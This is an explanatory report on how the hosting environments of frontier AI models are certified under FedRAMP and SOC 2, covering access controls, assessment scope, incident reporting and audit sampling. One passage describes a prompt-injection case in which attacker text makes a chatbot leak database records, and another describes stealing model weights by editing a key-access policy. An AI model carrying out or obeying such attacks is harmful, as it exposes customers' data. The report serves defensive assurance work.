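# Certifying the security and access controls of environments that host frontier AI models

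## What hosting a frontier model involves, and who vouches for it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, such as the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Most users don't have the weights and instead send text to a company's servers and get text back. The model's hosting environment consists of the servers, networks, accounts, software and staff procedures that the company uses to store and serve it.

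Outsiders rarely see inside the environments that host frontier models, so a bank or ministry that wants to send confidential documents to a hosted model has to rely on somebody else's examination of its environment. Two kinds of examination matter most here, and both existed before anyone hosted a frontier model. FedRAMP is the US government programme that certifies cloud services for use by federal agencies. SOC 2 is a report in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls (its safeguards, whether software settings or office procedures).

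### One request, from login to reply

Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company asks a hosted model to summarise a policyholder's medical file.

She logs in through a part of the environment that is mostly her employer's responsibility. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists multi-factor login, three user roles (member, admin and owner) and single sign-on, which lets staff use their employer's own login system. The account needs protecting because anyone who steals it can see whatever she can see, even if nothing has gone wrong in the provider's data centre. If the insurer's software sends the request instead, it presents a secret key to the provider's API, the interface through which programs reach the model.

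The request is encrypted as it crosses the internet. For its American and European regional addresses, OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt incoming traffic inside the chosen region. A supplier therefore handles the medical file in readable form before it reaches any model.

The text then reaches an inference server, a machine whose AI chips hold the weights in memory and compute the reply. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that the computation multiplies the inputs by the weights, so the inputs, weights and outputs must all be unencrypted. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist but are too slow at this scale. In a conventional set-up, the infrastructure provider, which owns the machine, can read anything in the host's memory, according to *Security Model*, the security documentation of the model developer Cohere.

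Confidential computing is the usual proposal for shutting out the machine's owner. The chip walls off a region of memory that even the operating system cannot read. The weights arrive encrypted, and the program inside that region must request the decryption key from a separate key service. It sends a remote attestation, which is a statement signed by the hardware about which software is running, together with a one-time public key. The key service checks the statement, then uses the public key to encrypt the decryption key so that only that program can read it. Anthropic describes this as a set of tools it "can use", which does not establish that it serves Claude this way.

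At this step, the model's integrity needs protection as well as its secrecy, because someone who alters the weights or the serving software changes the answers that customers receive. Pattern Labs and Anthropic identify the system that builds the serving software as an attractive target, since malicious code inserted there would run where weights and data become readable. Some protections can reduce availability. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline until a server needs to load the weights, which makes theft harder but presumably also slows down restarting a failed service.

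The developer's researchers have usually had the weights before the model is moved to isolated hardware. If training and fine-tuning happen outside that hardware, the developer's own storage contains an unencrypted copy.

Filters that run alongside the model check prompts and replies for misuse, so they also read customer content. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain the prompt, the response and the filters' results. Some features store more. One of OpenAI's main interfaces keeps responses for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off, and cached fragments of the computation can stay on the GPU machines for up to 24 hours. Approved customers can get "zero data retention", which removes their content from the abuse logs. Even then, the cache can remain, and OpenAI still keeps any image that a scan flags as possible child sexual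 abuse material for manual review.

The reply goes straight back to the claims handler unless the model is working as an agent, a system that takes actions through software tools. An agent may send part of the file to a third party's server during the request, and OpenAI notes that the third party's retention policy then applies to that data. The agent also needs credentials to use those tools, so it too has access, alongside the customers, administrators, researchers and suppliers. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) that operators log each agent's identity, its tool calls with their parameters, and its attempts to cross a boundary.

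Security requirements and access requirements apply all along this route. A security requirement sets out what an attacker must be unable to do. For example, OpenAI says it encrypts stored data with the AES-256 standard, so a stolen disk should be useless. An access requirement sets out who may do what. A company could encrypt every disk and still fail an access requirement by giving all its staff the key. According to OpenAI wording captured in July 2026 by ConductAtlas, a policy tracker, access to stored API business data is limited to specialised contractors and to authorised employees who need it for engineering support, abuse investigations or legal compliance.

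The 2026 argument over logs was about who could access them. Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention with its model Fable 5 because it detects some misuse only by comparing activity across time and accounts, as Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an alternative that the company previewed in August. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests, while the content stays either on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's under keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI staff would see the type of activity but not the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared the two policies. By September Anthropic was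 planning to put the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. In the meantime, it let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with zero retention, as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported.

### Who answers for which part

Cloud companies have long divided this work with their customers, an arrangement they call shared responsibility. The split depends on what the customer rents. According to Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, a customer who rents a platform looks after its own application, while a customer who buys finished software leaves the whole application to the provider but remains responsible for its data, its settings and deciding who may log in.

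The developer of a hosted model is responsible for the model and its infrastructure. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, notes that if the developer rents that infrastructure, the usual division of duties between a cloud provider and its customer also applies. The developer is then both the cloud provider's customer and a provider to its own customers.

CoSAI wants exactly one accountable party for each component, and uses an example of a data leak to show why. An attacker's text overrides the instructions of a company's chatbot, and the chatbot reveals personal data from a connected database. The model developer is accountable for how susceptible the model is to such text and for documenting that weakness. The cloud platform is accountable for isolation that keeps the damage from spreading, and the application's developer is accountable for the input checks and data restrictions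 that should have kept the chatbot out of the database. The company that deployed the chatbot had to classify the data and decide what the chatbot could access.

This is a good way to run an investigation, but it is less clear about who is responsible beforehand, because the framework's matrix marks the customer's part of the application and platform layers as "shared" for every managed service. CoSAI defines "shared" as complementary duties for both sides, which only helps if the parties have written those duties down. Agents change the division of responsibility again. In CoSAI's scheme, users are accountable for actions they start one at a time. As the agent needs less approval, accountability shifts to the application's developer, and later also to the agent platform.

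The environment also extends beyond the cloud supplier's boundary. Anthropic states on its support pages that its data policies for certain powerful models "follow the model", and they apply on other companies' clouds too. The retention rule applied to customers who had zero-retention arrangements and used Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's platforms.

### Five acts of assurance

OpenAI's security page shows similar-looking badges for SOC 2, three ISO certifications and a "STAR Level One Self-Assessment". These provide quite different kinds of assurance: an accountant's opinion, certificates and the company's own answers, respectively.

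A claim is what a company states about itself, including what it states about other people's work. OpenAI's statement that it "successfully completed a SOC 2 audit" is a claim. The audit report is a separate document, and a careful buyer asks for it.

An assessment examines evidence against stated criteria. FedRAMP (2026) distinguishes verification, which confirms that a provider has carried out the required practices, from validation, which confirms that its security measures suit their purpose and support the expected outcome. The provider usually hires the independent assessor, and FedRAMP advises assessors to keep enough distance from the provider to challenge its claims.

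In an attestation report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on claims that the company's management makes about its controls. Management speaks first and the accountant responds. (Remote attestation, the hardware's signed statement, has nothing to do with this. The shared word is an accident.)

A certification declares that a service has met the certifying body's rules. The organisation that will use the service gives an authorisation when it decides to accept the risk. US federal agencies do this by issuing an authority to operate (ATO). FedRAMP defines the certification package as information an agency can use in making that decision, so the agency still has to decide for itself.

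| Act | Who speaks | To whom | Who bears the risk if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The company | Buyers and the public | Buyers who relied on it; the company, where a contract or the law holds it to its word |
| Assessment | An assessor, often one the company hired | The company and whoever will use the findings | Those who act on the findings; the assessor's standing |
| Attestation report | An independent accountant | Management and the customers who receive the report | Those customers; the accountant answers for the opinion, not for the systems |
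| Certification | The certifying body | All prospective customers | Every customer who relies on it; the body's credibility |
| Authorisation | A responsible official at the customer | The official's own organisation | That organisation, which has agreed to bear it |

The customer carries some of the risk in every row, but the last row is the only one where someone on the customer's side has formally agreed to carry it.

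Until 2026, FedRAMP itself blurred the last two by calling its certificate a "FedRAMP authorization". *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that FedRAMP changed the term to avoid confusion with an agency's authority to operate. FedRAMP defines its new certification classes as categories of assurance that the provider supplies, though the same summary describes them as levels of security. The two differ because a well-defended service can supply little evidence.

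Independence is the main reason to prefer the later rows to the first. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders are right to distrust AI companies "checking their own homework", given the record of self-assessment in other industries. They also warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. An authorisation therefore needs continued review. Draft rules from May 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026) would require an agency to tell FedRAMP if a provider's ongoing reports raise concerns serious enough that the agency may stop using the service.

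### What falls inside an assessment

Every finding applies only to the assessment scope, the set of systems that the assessor covered. Under FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), a provider must include everything likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The provider sets and documents the scope itself. "Federal customer data" means data that an agency or its users supply, and excludes account information and the telemetry that the provider generates.

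"Scope" also refers to a separate question, whether an agency needs a certified service at all. FedRAMP gives the example of an AI coding assistant, which falls within the programme when used on an agency's private code but not when used on public code. Only the agency can decide which case applies.

Inheritance means relying on a supplier's already assessed controls instead of assessing them again. For example, the US Department of Agriculture patches and administers a cloud platform on which other agencies run their applications. Those agencies inherit the platform's security controls and manage their own applications.

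When a model developer rents servers from a cloud company, the cloud company's assessment covers the buildings, the hardware, the software that separates one tenant from another, and the key service. The developer inherits all of that, and its own assessor never visits the data centre. The developer's assessment covers the serving software, the administrators' accounts, the logs, and the policy on who may ask the key service to decrypt the weights.

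Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe what an attacker can do after taking over one of the developer's administrator accounts. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in cloud storage, finds the key that protects them, edits the access policy to add himself, and decrypts the files. Every inherited control still works as the cloud company's assessor found it. The failure is in the developer's own controls, and an assessment would have caught it in advance only if somebody had checked who could edit that policy.

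Suppose the developer also keeps a spare copy of the weights on a research cluster that never touches customer data. Someone who stole that copy would get the model but no customer files. If the certification's scope is defined by customer data, the developer can fairly argue for excluding the cluster, and the resulting certificate would be accurate. An assessor could object that the cluster supplies new versions to the live service and so affects the integrity of customers' data. The word "likely" in FedRAMP's rule allows both readings.

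## ChatGPT Enterprise and Perplexity under FedRAMP

ChatGPT Enterprise, the edition of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to organisations, was the first AI service that FedRAMP agreed to examine ahead of other services in its queue. In August 2025 the Chief Information Officers Council, which brings together the technology heads of federal agencies, wrote to FedRAMP's board that the council urgently wanted chatbots that federal staff could use every day. Later that month the General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, announced that FedRAMP would prioritise such services.

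FedRAMP (2025) set five criteria. A service needed business features such as single sign-on and role-based access. Its provider had to guarantee that anything a model learned from a customer's data would stay in that customer's environment unless the customer agreed otherwise. The service had to be on GSA's purchasing schedule, and either five large agencies had to want it or the council had to recommend it. The provider also had to be able to meet the requirements of FedRAMP 20x, the programme's newer route, within two months. None of the criteria concerns the secrecy of the model weights or the model's behaviour. FedRAMP offered providers that met the criteria extra help before submission, and more help afterwards to encourage agencies to adopt the service. It is odd for FedRAMP to promote a service when it also decides whether that service passes.

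FedRAMP's change log shows that ChatGPT was added to the list on 2 September 2025 (FedRAMP, 2026). OpenAI planned to reach Low, the least demanding of FedRAMP's three levels at the time, by early November. The federal government was shut down for all of October and the first part of November. FedRAMP's marketplace, its public register of services, lists 9 January 2026 as the date of OpenAI's certification. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API had reached Moderate, the next level up. The January date is presumably when OpenAI reached Low, although the marketplace entry is now labelled Moderate.

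FedRAMP ran the Moderate pilot as a supervised experiment. FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026) summarises a conference talk about it by Nicole Thompson, FedRAMP's security director. Three providers that had succeeded in the Low pilot each got five or six hours with FedRAMP's leadership before submitting their packages, and twelve more providers joined in January.

Perplexity sells a search service that answers in prose using other companies' language models, as FedScoop noted in November 2025, when Perplexity became the second company to gain priority. The service held a Low certification from 1 February 2026, according to an earlier copy of its marketplace entry, FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*. On 29 October FedRAMP granted it the first full 20x certification in Class C, the class that replaced Moderate. Secureframe, a compliance software company, explains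 that "full" means the service met every rule in the Consolidated Rules for 2026, while earlier holders had met lighter pilot requirements. OpenAI is one of those earlier holders. The two companies had to supply different evidence, but this doesn't establish that Perplexity is harder to break into.

Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, gave the marketplace counts for early November. Seven services had full certifications in Class A, the new entry class, and Perplexity had the only full certification in Class C. Another 12 services in Class B and about 14 in Class C, including ChatGPT, had pilot certifications. No service had a full Class B certification or any 20x Class D certification. Nearly 100 products had begun the process. Copies of the marketplace from late November still show OpenAI with a pilot certification.

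Google and Anthropic have taken both routes. Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview* lists Gemini for Government at High, as part of Google Cloud's much larger certification under the older rules, and at 20x Class B, the successor to Low. Anthropic has applied under 20x, but on 23 November FedRAMP still showed that application as "not yet certified", with no class and no agency authorisations. Agencies can still use Claude at the High level. Claude for Government, a separate application, became generally available with that authorisation on 30 September, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*. Amazon's and Google's government clouds also offer Claude. Claude Enterprise, the ordinary business edition, has no FedRAMP authorisation.

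Whether Claude is FedRAMP certified depends on the cloud service that hosts it. Anthropic explains that FedRAMP certifies cloud services and that a model is a software component inside one. Certification also doesn't oblige the government to buy a service. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* recounts that in February 2026 the Trump administration directed agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology in a dispute over military uses. The dispute was unrelated to the security of Anthropic's servers.

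### Certification first, authorisation second

The older route is called Rev5, after the fifth revision of SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards institute NIST. For Moderate, a provider had to implement more than 325 controls, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Procurement Sciences Achieves FedRAMP Moderate Authorization*. The provider also had to document them in a package that could run to thousands of pages, hire an outside assessor, and find a sponsor, meaning a federal agency willing to be the first to authorize its service. The provider can apply for certification only after the sponsor completes its own authority to operate (ATO) and sends FedRAMP the signed letter.

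Thompson said in the talk that FedTech covered that many providers got stuck at sponsorship because authorising a new service was a lot of work for the first agency. C1Secure (2026) estimates that the old process cost $250,000 to $1 million and took 12 to 15 months. The company sells software for the new process, so it has a reason to make the old one look bad.

Under 20x, the provider needs no sponsor. It first lists the service in the marketplace and chooses a class. It then sets the assessment scope and gathers evidence for each Key Security Indicator (KSI), a security outcome it must demonstrate. FedRAMP (2026) requires a package with an overview, a "Security Decision Record" and a real or sample copy of the report the provider will later issue to agencies. Some of the package must be machine-readable. The provider must have checked within the previous seven days that the package is current.

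An independent assessor then examines the service. For Classes B to D, the assessor must be one that FedRAMP recognises, and the assessment must be no more than three months old when the provider applies. An assessor can refresh an older assessment, up to a limit of nine months, by reviewing only what has changed. The provider must submit the application itself and is accountable for everything in it, including material written by the assessor or a consultant. FedRAMP says it used to let assessors apply on a provider's behalf, but that this confused people about who was responsible.

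FedRAMP reviews the application and decides whether to certify. Assessment and certification were less separate in at least one case during the pilot. Google Cloud names FedRAMP as the independent assessor for Gemini's 20x certification, while an outside firm, Coalfire, assessed its High packages.

After FedRAMP certifies a service, each agency decides whether to authorise its use by issuing an ATO. According to Will, Perplexity's certification "allows" GSA and the Department of Agriculture to use the service. Strictly, the agencies' own ATOs do that, and both agencies have presumably issued one. OpenAI's marketplace entry showed one authorisation in late November. FedRAMP says agencies already use the pilot services widely, but admits that it lacks the data to show this in the marketplace.

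Dropping the sponsor removes a real obstacle for small companies, but it also removes the one customer that had to study the service with its own data at stake before anyone else could rely on the certificate. Under 20x, each agency has to do that work afterwards. FedTech reported in May that most agencies had not yet reviewed a 20x package and that many weren't sure what to do with one. If an agency relies on the certificate alone, nobody on the customer's side will have examined the service. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced that the program will accept no new Rev5 applications after 11 June 2027, so sponsorship will matter less and less.

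### What counts as evidence of controlled access

C1Secure counts 46 KSIs under the current rules. Platform28's *FedRAMP 20x Key Security Indicators*, a vendor's guide from the pilot period, counted 61 for Moderate. The number fell partly because FedRAMP combined four indicators about staff training into one and folded the indicator for multi-factor login into another about passwordless login.

During the pilot, FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* required a short summary of each KSI. Among other things, the provider had to state its goals with clear pass and fail criteria, identify the people or machines it would check, and describe the automated checks and how often they ran. For Class C, the current rules require at least two automated methods per KSI and six months of results. A service too new to have those results can still be certified if the mechanisms are in place and the provider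 commits to meeting the requirement.

Six of the KSIs concern identity and access, and three of those six cover most of what an outsider would want to know about an AI company's staff accounts.

The KSI on passwordless login calls for secure passwordless methods "when feasible", and otherwise strong passwords with phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication. A hardware security key is phishing-resistant because it responds only to the genuine site, whereas a fake login page can collect a text-message code and pass it on to the real one. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, points to such keys as a way to meet the requirement. A provider that required a key for every employee who can reach the live service could run two automated checks. The first would list every account with that access and the login methods it permits, and the second would search the login records for sessions that began without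 a key. The first check would find a contractor's forgotten account that still accepted text-message codes, even if nobody had used it for months.

That account would have failed under Rev5 too. The corresponding control, in FedRAMP's *Identification and Authentication*, requires a provider to identify each user uniquely, and FedRAMP's guidance adds that multi-factor login must resist phishing. Rev5 and 20x are about equally strict here, but they require different evidence. A Rev5 provider described how it met the control and an assessor tested it at a point in time, whereas a 20x provider keeps producing results. The 20x indicator is also broad, and FedRAMP's *Identity and Access Management* (2026) links it to 17 entries in the NIST catalogue.

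A second KSI, as quoted by the identity-checking company Trust Swiftly, requires the provider to use automation to manage the lifecycle and privileges of all accounts, roles and groups. A plausible test would compare the personnel system with the list of active accounts every day and fail if anyone who left the day before could still log in. The provider could also record how long each removal took. Neither check would detect a new researcher who was entitled to an account but was given far too much access.

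The third covers least privilege, which means that "each user or device can only access the resources they need". AWS suggests a tool that finds unused permissions, and roles that expire after a set time. These would help against the attack described earlier, where someone takes over an administrator's account and edits the policy on who may decrypt the weights. If 30 administrators can edit that policy and only two have ever done so, the tool would find 28 permissions that the company could remove. A thief could still take over one of the two remaining accounts, but expiring roles would limit when they could use it.

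The value of these checks depends on the pass criteria, which the provider writes. One company might allow 24 hours to close a departed employee's account and another might allow a week, and both could report six months of perfect results. An automated check also finds problems only in the systems it queries. The assessor is supposed to catch a weak criterion or a missing system, and an agency can too if it reads the package. According to the blog post that Will quotes, FedRAMP considers this approach better than the alternative of judging products on a narrative paragraph about their capabilities. That limited claim seems right, since an assessor can rerun a query but can't do much with a paragraph except ask whether it is true.

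### What the classes mean

| Class | Older level | Presumed adequate for | Automated checks per KSI (20x) | History of results (20x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Pilots, testing and uses with negligible risk | Optional | Optional |
| B | Low | Most low-impact systems; some others with extra safeguards | One, recommended | Recommended |
| C | Moderate | Most low- and moderate-impact systems; some high-impact ones with extra safeguards | Two | Six months |
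| D | High | Most systems at any impact level | Four | 18 months |

According to FedRAMP, a class indicates "the level of assurance provided, not the level of security or protection provided". Assurance here means the depth, frequency and quality of the information that agencies get. Supplying this information is expensive, and FedRAMP notes that many companies with excellent security will pay only for Class A or B so that they can keep government prices close to commercial ones. Gemini for Government, for example, has both a High certification and a Class B one. Google has made different commitments about evidence in the two packages, so having both certifications doesn't imply that Gemini is both well and poorly defended.

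FedRAMP's labels and guidance make it easy to mistake Class C for a safer rating than Class B. Its marketplace prints the old level beside the new letter, as in "Class C (Moderate)", and its guidance lets agencies use the class to gauge quickly how much a provider has invested in security.

The impact levels in the table apply to the agency's own system. The agency has to assess how much harm would follow if information in that system was leaked, wrongly changed or made unavailable. Drafting public notices with ChatGPT might be low impact. Summarising disability claimants' medical files would be higher, and the agency might accept Class C evidence only if its staff remove names before uploading the files. The agency then records in its authorisation what it configures and operates itself, and which safeguards it has added.

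Class A requires much less. FedRAMP accepts a recent SOC 2 Type II report as a starting point and makes only seven KSIs mandatory. Those seven include passwordless login and account automation but not least privilege.

### Which parts of an AI company the scope rule covers

The KSIs apply within the assessment scope, so the scope rule determines which systems the evidence covers. FedRAMP requires a provider to include in the scope every information resource "likely to handle federal customer data" and any other resource likely to affect whether that data stays confidential, accurate and available.

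Some parts of an AI company clearly handle the data, such as the servers that receive prompts, the machines that run the model, the storage for past conversations, the misuse filters and any logs that contain prompts. Other parts never hold a prompt but fall under the second half of the rule, because whoever controls them could expose or alter customer data. These include administrators' accounts, the key service and the system that builds the serving software.

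The same test determines which suppliers are in scope. For each one, the provider must document how and why it uses the supplier and what it has done to limit the potential harm to federal data. The supplier doesn't necessarily need its own FedRAMP certification, and since 2 November the marketplace has listed each service's certified and uncertified third-party resources separately. That list is worth checking for Perplexity. If its certified service sends an official's question to a model on another company's servers, those servers handle federal customer data. If Perplexity runs the model on machines it controls, the other company has supplied software and may never see the question.

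FedRAMP generally doesn't cover software that a customer installs, including mobile apps and desktop programs that the provider doesn't fully manage. This matters more for AI than it once did for software such as email apps. In April, OpenAI promised that agencies would be able to use the app for Codex, its coding agent, connected to the certified service. FedRAMP would cover the servers behind the app, but probably not the program on an official's laptop, which may be able to read files and run commands there.

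It is harder to tell whether training clusters are in scope. If OpenAI does not train on an agency's data, the cluster never handles that data, so the first half of the rule excludes it. (If a provider fine-tuned a model on the agency's documents, the machines that did so would be in scope.) The second half could still include the cluster, given the earlier objection that a cluster supplying new versions to the live service affects customers' data. The objection is sound, but its limits are unclear. Applied broadly, it would bring in every source of training data and most of the company, while FedRAMP wrote the rule to help providers draw narrow boundaries and avoid unnecessary review.

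A provider can therefore probably leave out the training cluster, provided it controls how a finished model enters the live service. An agency reading the package should ask who can approve new weights and how the service confirms that it has loaded the approved ones. Those accounts and checks affect customer data, so leaving them out would be difficult to defend.

The same logic applies to research sandboxes, the closed-off systems where staff try out unreleased models. A sandbox can stay out of scope if it shares nothing with the live service, but a shared login system or administrator gives an intruder a way from one to the other, so at least the shared part belongs in scope.

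The rule does not specifically protect the model weights. The certified controls protect the copy on the live servers because those servers also process customer data, but they do not extend to copies elsewhere. A provider may describe its other systems in a supplement to the package, but it must mark that material as separate, and FedRAMP does not certify those systems.

### Reports, incidents and new models

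A certified provider must publish an ongoing certification report every quarter. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the rules, the report lists the vulnerabilities the provider has chosen to accept, major changes to the service, the agencies that use it directly, and any reported incidents. If there were none, the provider must attest to that. FedRAMP also runs quarterly tests of the security inboxes that providers must maintain.

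Providers used to have one hour to report any security incident. The deadline now depends on the certification class and on a five-step scale of harm to customers. It ranges from 15 minutes for the three most severe steps in Class D to one business day for a minimal incident in Class A or B. Providers send further reports until the service has recovered. They also keep a status service where agencies can check for outages over at least the past 30 days.

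A reportable incident is one that affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. Theft of an agency's conversations clearly qualifies, but theft of model weights from a training cluster that holds no federal data probably does not, even if it is serious for the company or for people worried about who else can now run the model. The old wording covered "potential" losses, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects the new wording to reduce what providers must report.

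The provider decides which of three categories a change to the service falls into. "Routine recurring" changes are part of normal operations and need no notice. "Adaptive" changes introduce no substantial risk that needs in-depth assessment, and the provider must notify FedRAMP and its agency customers within ten business days of finishing them. "Transformative" changes do introduce such risks, so the provider must give notice 30 business days before starting, again with its final plans ten business days before starting, and twice more afterwards.

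New models arrive often. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 in its certified environment when it announced the Moderate authorisation. Anthropic added its latest model to Claude for Government about a week after Amazon had offered it in its government cloud, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*. It isn't obvious which category of change a new model belongs in. The servers, logins and encryption may all stay the same, which suggests an adaptive change, and a company that replaces models every few weeks could even call it routine. But a model that is better at using tools can do more damage with the same permissions, which is a reason to assess it in depth. The three definitions are based on risks to the system's security, so the category depends on whether the provider counts the model's abilities among those risks.

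Existing certifications come under the new rules on 1 January 2027, but FedRAMP allows a grace period on the certification and scope rules until the first independent assessment that begins after that date. An agency that uses ChatGPT early in 2027 may therefore still be relying on evidence from the pilot.

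## SOC 2 reports on AI companies

Private companies that buy access to hosted models usually ask for a SOC 2 report and rarely deal with FedRAMP. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a SOC 2 report. OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, its site for security documents, lists two recent consecutive reports, covering January to June 2025 and July 2025 to June 2026. Both cover security, availability, confidentiality and privacy.

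The 2025 report covered the API and three business editions of ChatGPT, and coverage has since grown. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, lists eight products for businesses and schools and marks six, including Codex, as covered by SOC 2 and two ISO standards. It does not list the ChatGPT plans for individuals.

Anthropic lists SOC 2 Type I and Type II, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 for commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API, but does not list the period the SOC 2 report covers. A separate page deals with consumer plans, including the coding tool Claude Code when used through a consumer account. Claude Code is also part of Claude for Enterprise. According to *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), from the Texas programme that certifies cloud services (TX-RAMP), Claude for Enterprise runs within the production systems covered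 by Anthropic's SOC 2 Type II assessment. An employer can therefore safely assume that the report applies to Claude Code used through Claude for Enterprise, but not to Claude Code used through a consumer account.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes its full report. OpenAI gives its report to customers with an account on the portal, and Anthropic provides copies on request. Salesforce, a business software company, also shares OpenAI's report, but its *SOC 2 Report* page requires readers to first accept confidentiality terms on their employer's behalf. Salesforce lists a separate report for Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models. Customers who use the models through Microsoft need Microsoft's report, because Microsoft runs those servers.

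A company can also obtain a SOC 3 report, a public summary of the same audit. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, has obtained one. Goodfire's *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance* says that the auditor found no exceptions, meaning no instances in which a control failed to work as described.

### Inside a report

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, has published its entire SOC 2 report. AI companies give METR access to unreleased models, so it holds credentials and data that an attacker would want. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) has the same basic structure as the confidential reports on larger companies.

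| Part | Who writes it | What METR's report contains |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Management | One page vouching for the description and the design of the controls |
| System description | Management | The testing platform, its staff, data and suppliers |
| Criteria | The accountants' professional body; management chooses the categories | Security only |
| Controls | Management | For example, a quarterly review of who has access |
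| Tests and results | The auditor | None, because this is a Type I report |
| Opinion | The auditor | A favourable opinion with two conditions |

In the assertion, management confirms "to the best of our knowledge and belief" that the description is accurate and that the controls are suitably designed. The auditor, the Florida firm Insight Assurance, gives its opinion on the same two points in almost the same words. Both documents are dated 16 December 2025 but cover the platform as it stood on 1 August.

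The system description identifies what the auditor examined. METR describes a platform that runs automated tests on AI models, a staff of about 30, and four categories of data. The most sensitive category includes information about the performance, and even the existence, of unreleased models. The scope includes the production platform and the systems that build its software and manage its passwords and keys, but excludes developers' sandboxes and non-production accounts.

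SOC 2 reports use the trust services criteria of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report must cover security, and companies can choose to add the others. METR added none, while OpenAI added all but processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely, accurately and on time. Customers could not have learned whether ChatGPT's answers are right even if OpenAI had added that category, because an auditor would measure processing against what the company has promised, and OpenAI does not promise that the answers are always correct.

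The criteria are general, and each company writes the controls meant to meet them. One security criterion requires a company to remove people's credentials when they lose the right to access. METR meets it with quarterly access reviews and a checklist for departing staff, and under its description, it has three days to close a leaver's accounts. As with the pass criteria in FedRAMP 20x, another company could set a looser limit if its auditor accepted the design as suitable.

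The control described in a SOC 2 report can also be weaker than the organization's actual practice. METR's blog post *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that METR's central login system accepts only FIDO2, the standard behind phishing-resistant security keys. The corresponding control in the SOC 2 report requires "a unique username, password, MFA, and/or SSH keys". (MFA is multi-factor authentication, and an SSH key is a file that lets a user log in to a server.) METR could stop requiring FIDO2 and still satisfy the control as written. A customer concerned about phishing would learn more from the blog post than from the audited report, but no auditor has given an opinion on the post.

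The same post calls the report a "SOC 2 Type I certification", which is a common but inaccurate name for an accountant's opinion.

### From design to operation

In a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls, as designed, would be good enough on a given date. Insight Assurance's opinion on METR holds only "if its controls operated effectively as of that date". The auditor had to check that the platform existed as described, but did not test whether, for example, METR had always closed accounts on time when people left.

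A Type II report adds those tests and covers a period of time. OneMeta's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 2)* (2025), which covers a software company's product, gives an opinion on the "operating effectiveness" of controls from August to October 2024. Its final part includes a section on tests of controls, which METR's report lacks.

The length of the period affects how much evidence the auditor can examine. If a company reviews everyone's access once a quarter, the auditor has one review to examine for a three-month report, but would have four for a twelve-month report like OpenAI's latest. A yearly exercise, such as a disaster recovery rehearsal, may not take place during a three-month period.

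To test the three-day rule for leavers, an auditor would typically get a list of everyone who left during the period, select a sample, and compare each person's departure date with the date the company closed their account. If the company closed one account on the ninth day, the report would list this as an exception, usually with management's explanation. The auditor must then judge how much it matters. If the person never logged in after leaving and the next quarterly review would have caught the account, the auditor may still give a clean opinion. If late closures were common and no other control compensated for them, the auditor should qualify the opinion, which means stating that the company did not meet part of the criteria.

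A company can therefore receive a clean opinion even if its report lists exceptions. OpenAI says publicly that an independent auditor evaluated its products "to confirm that our controls align with industry standards". That wording would fit a report with no exceptions or with several, and only someone who has read the test results knows which.

### What 25 clean samples can establish

Auditors usually test a control that operates hundreds of times a year on a sample. Suppose a company grants staff access to its production systems 600 times in a year, and 4% of those grants (24 of them) lacked proper approval. The auditor picks 25 grants at random. Each pick has a 96% chance of being a proper one, so the chance that all 25 are proper is

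0.96^25 ≈ 0.36.

So the auditor finds no exceptions about 36% of the time, even though the company has 24 improper grants. The formula assumes a very large number of grants; with exactly 600, the figure is about 35%. If only 1% of grants were improper, the auditor would find no exceptions 78% of the time.

A customer who sees a clean sample has the opposite problem, which is to work out how high the true failure rate could be. The usual approach is to find the rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time, and to rule out anything higher with 95% confidence. For a clean sample of 25, that rate is about 11%, since 0.89^25 is a little over 0.05. Ruling out a rate of 4% takes a clean sample of 74, and ruling out 1% takes 299. A sample of 25 can detect a control that people routinely ignore, but a clean result is weak evidence that they almost always follow the control.

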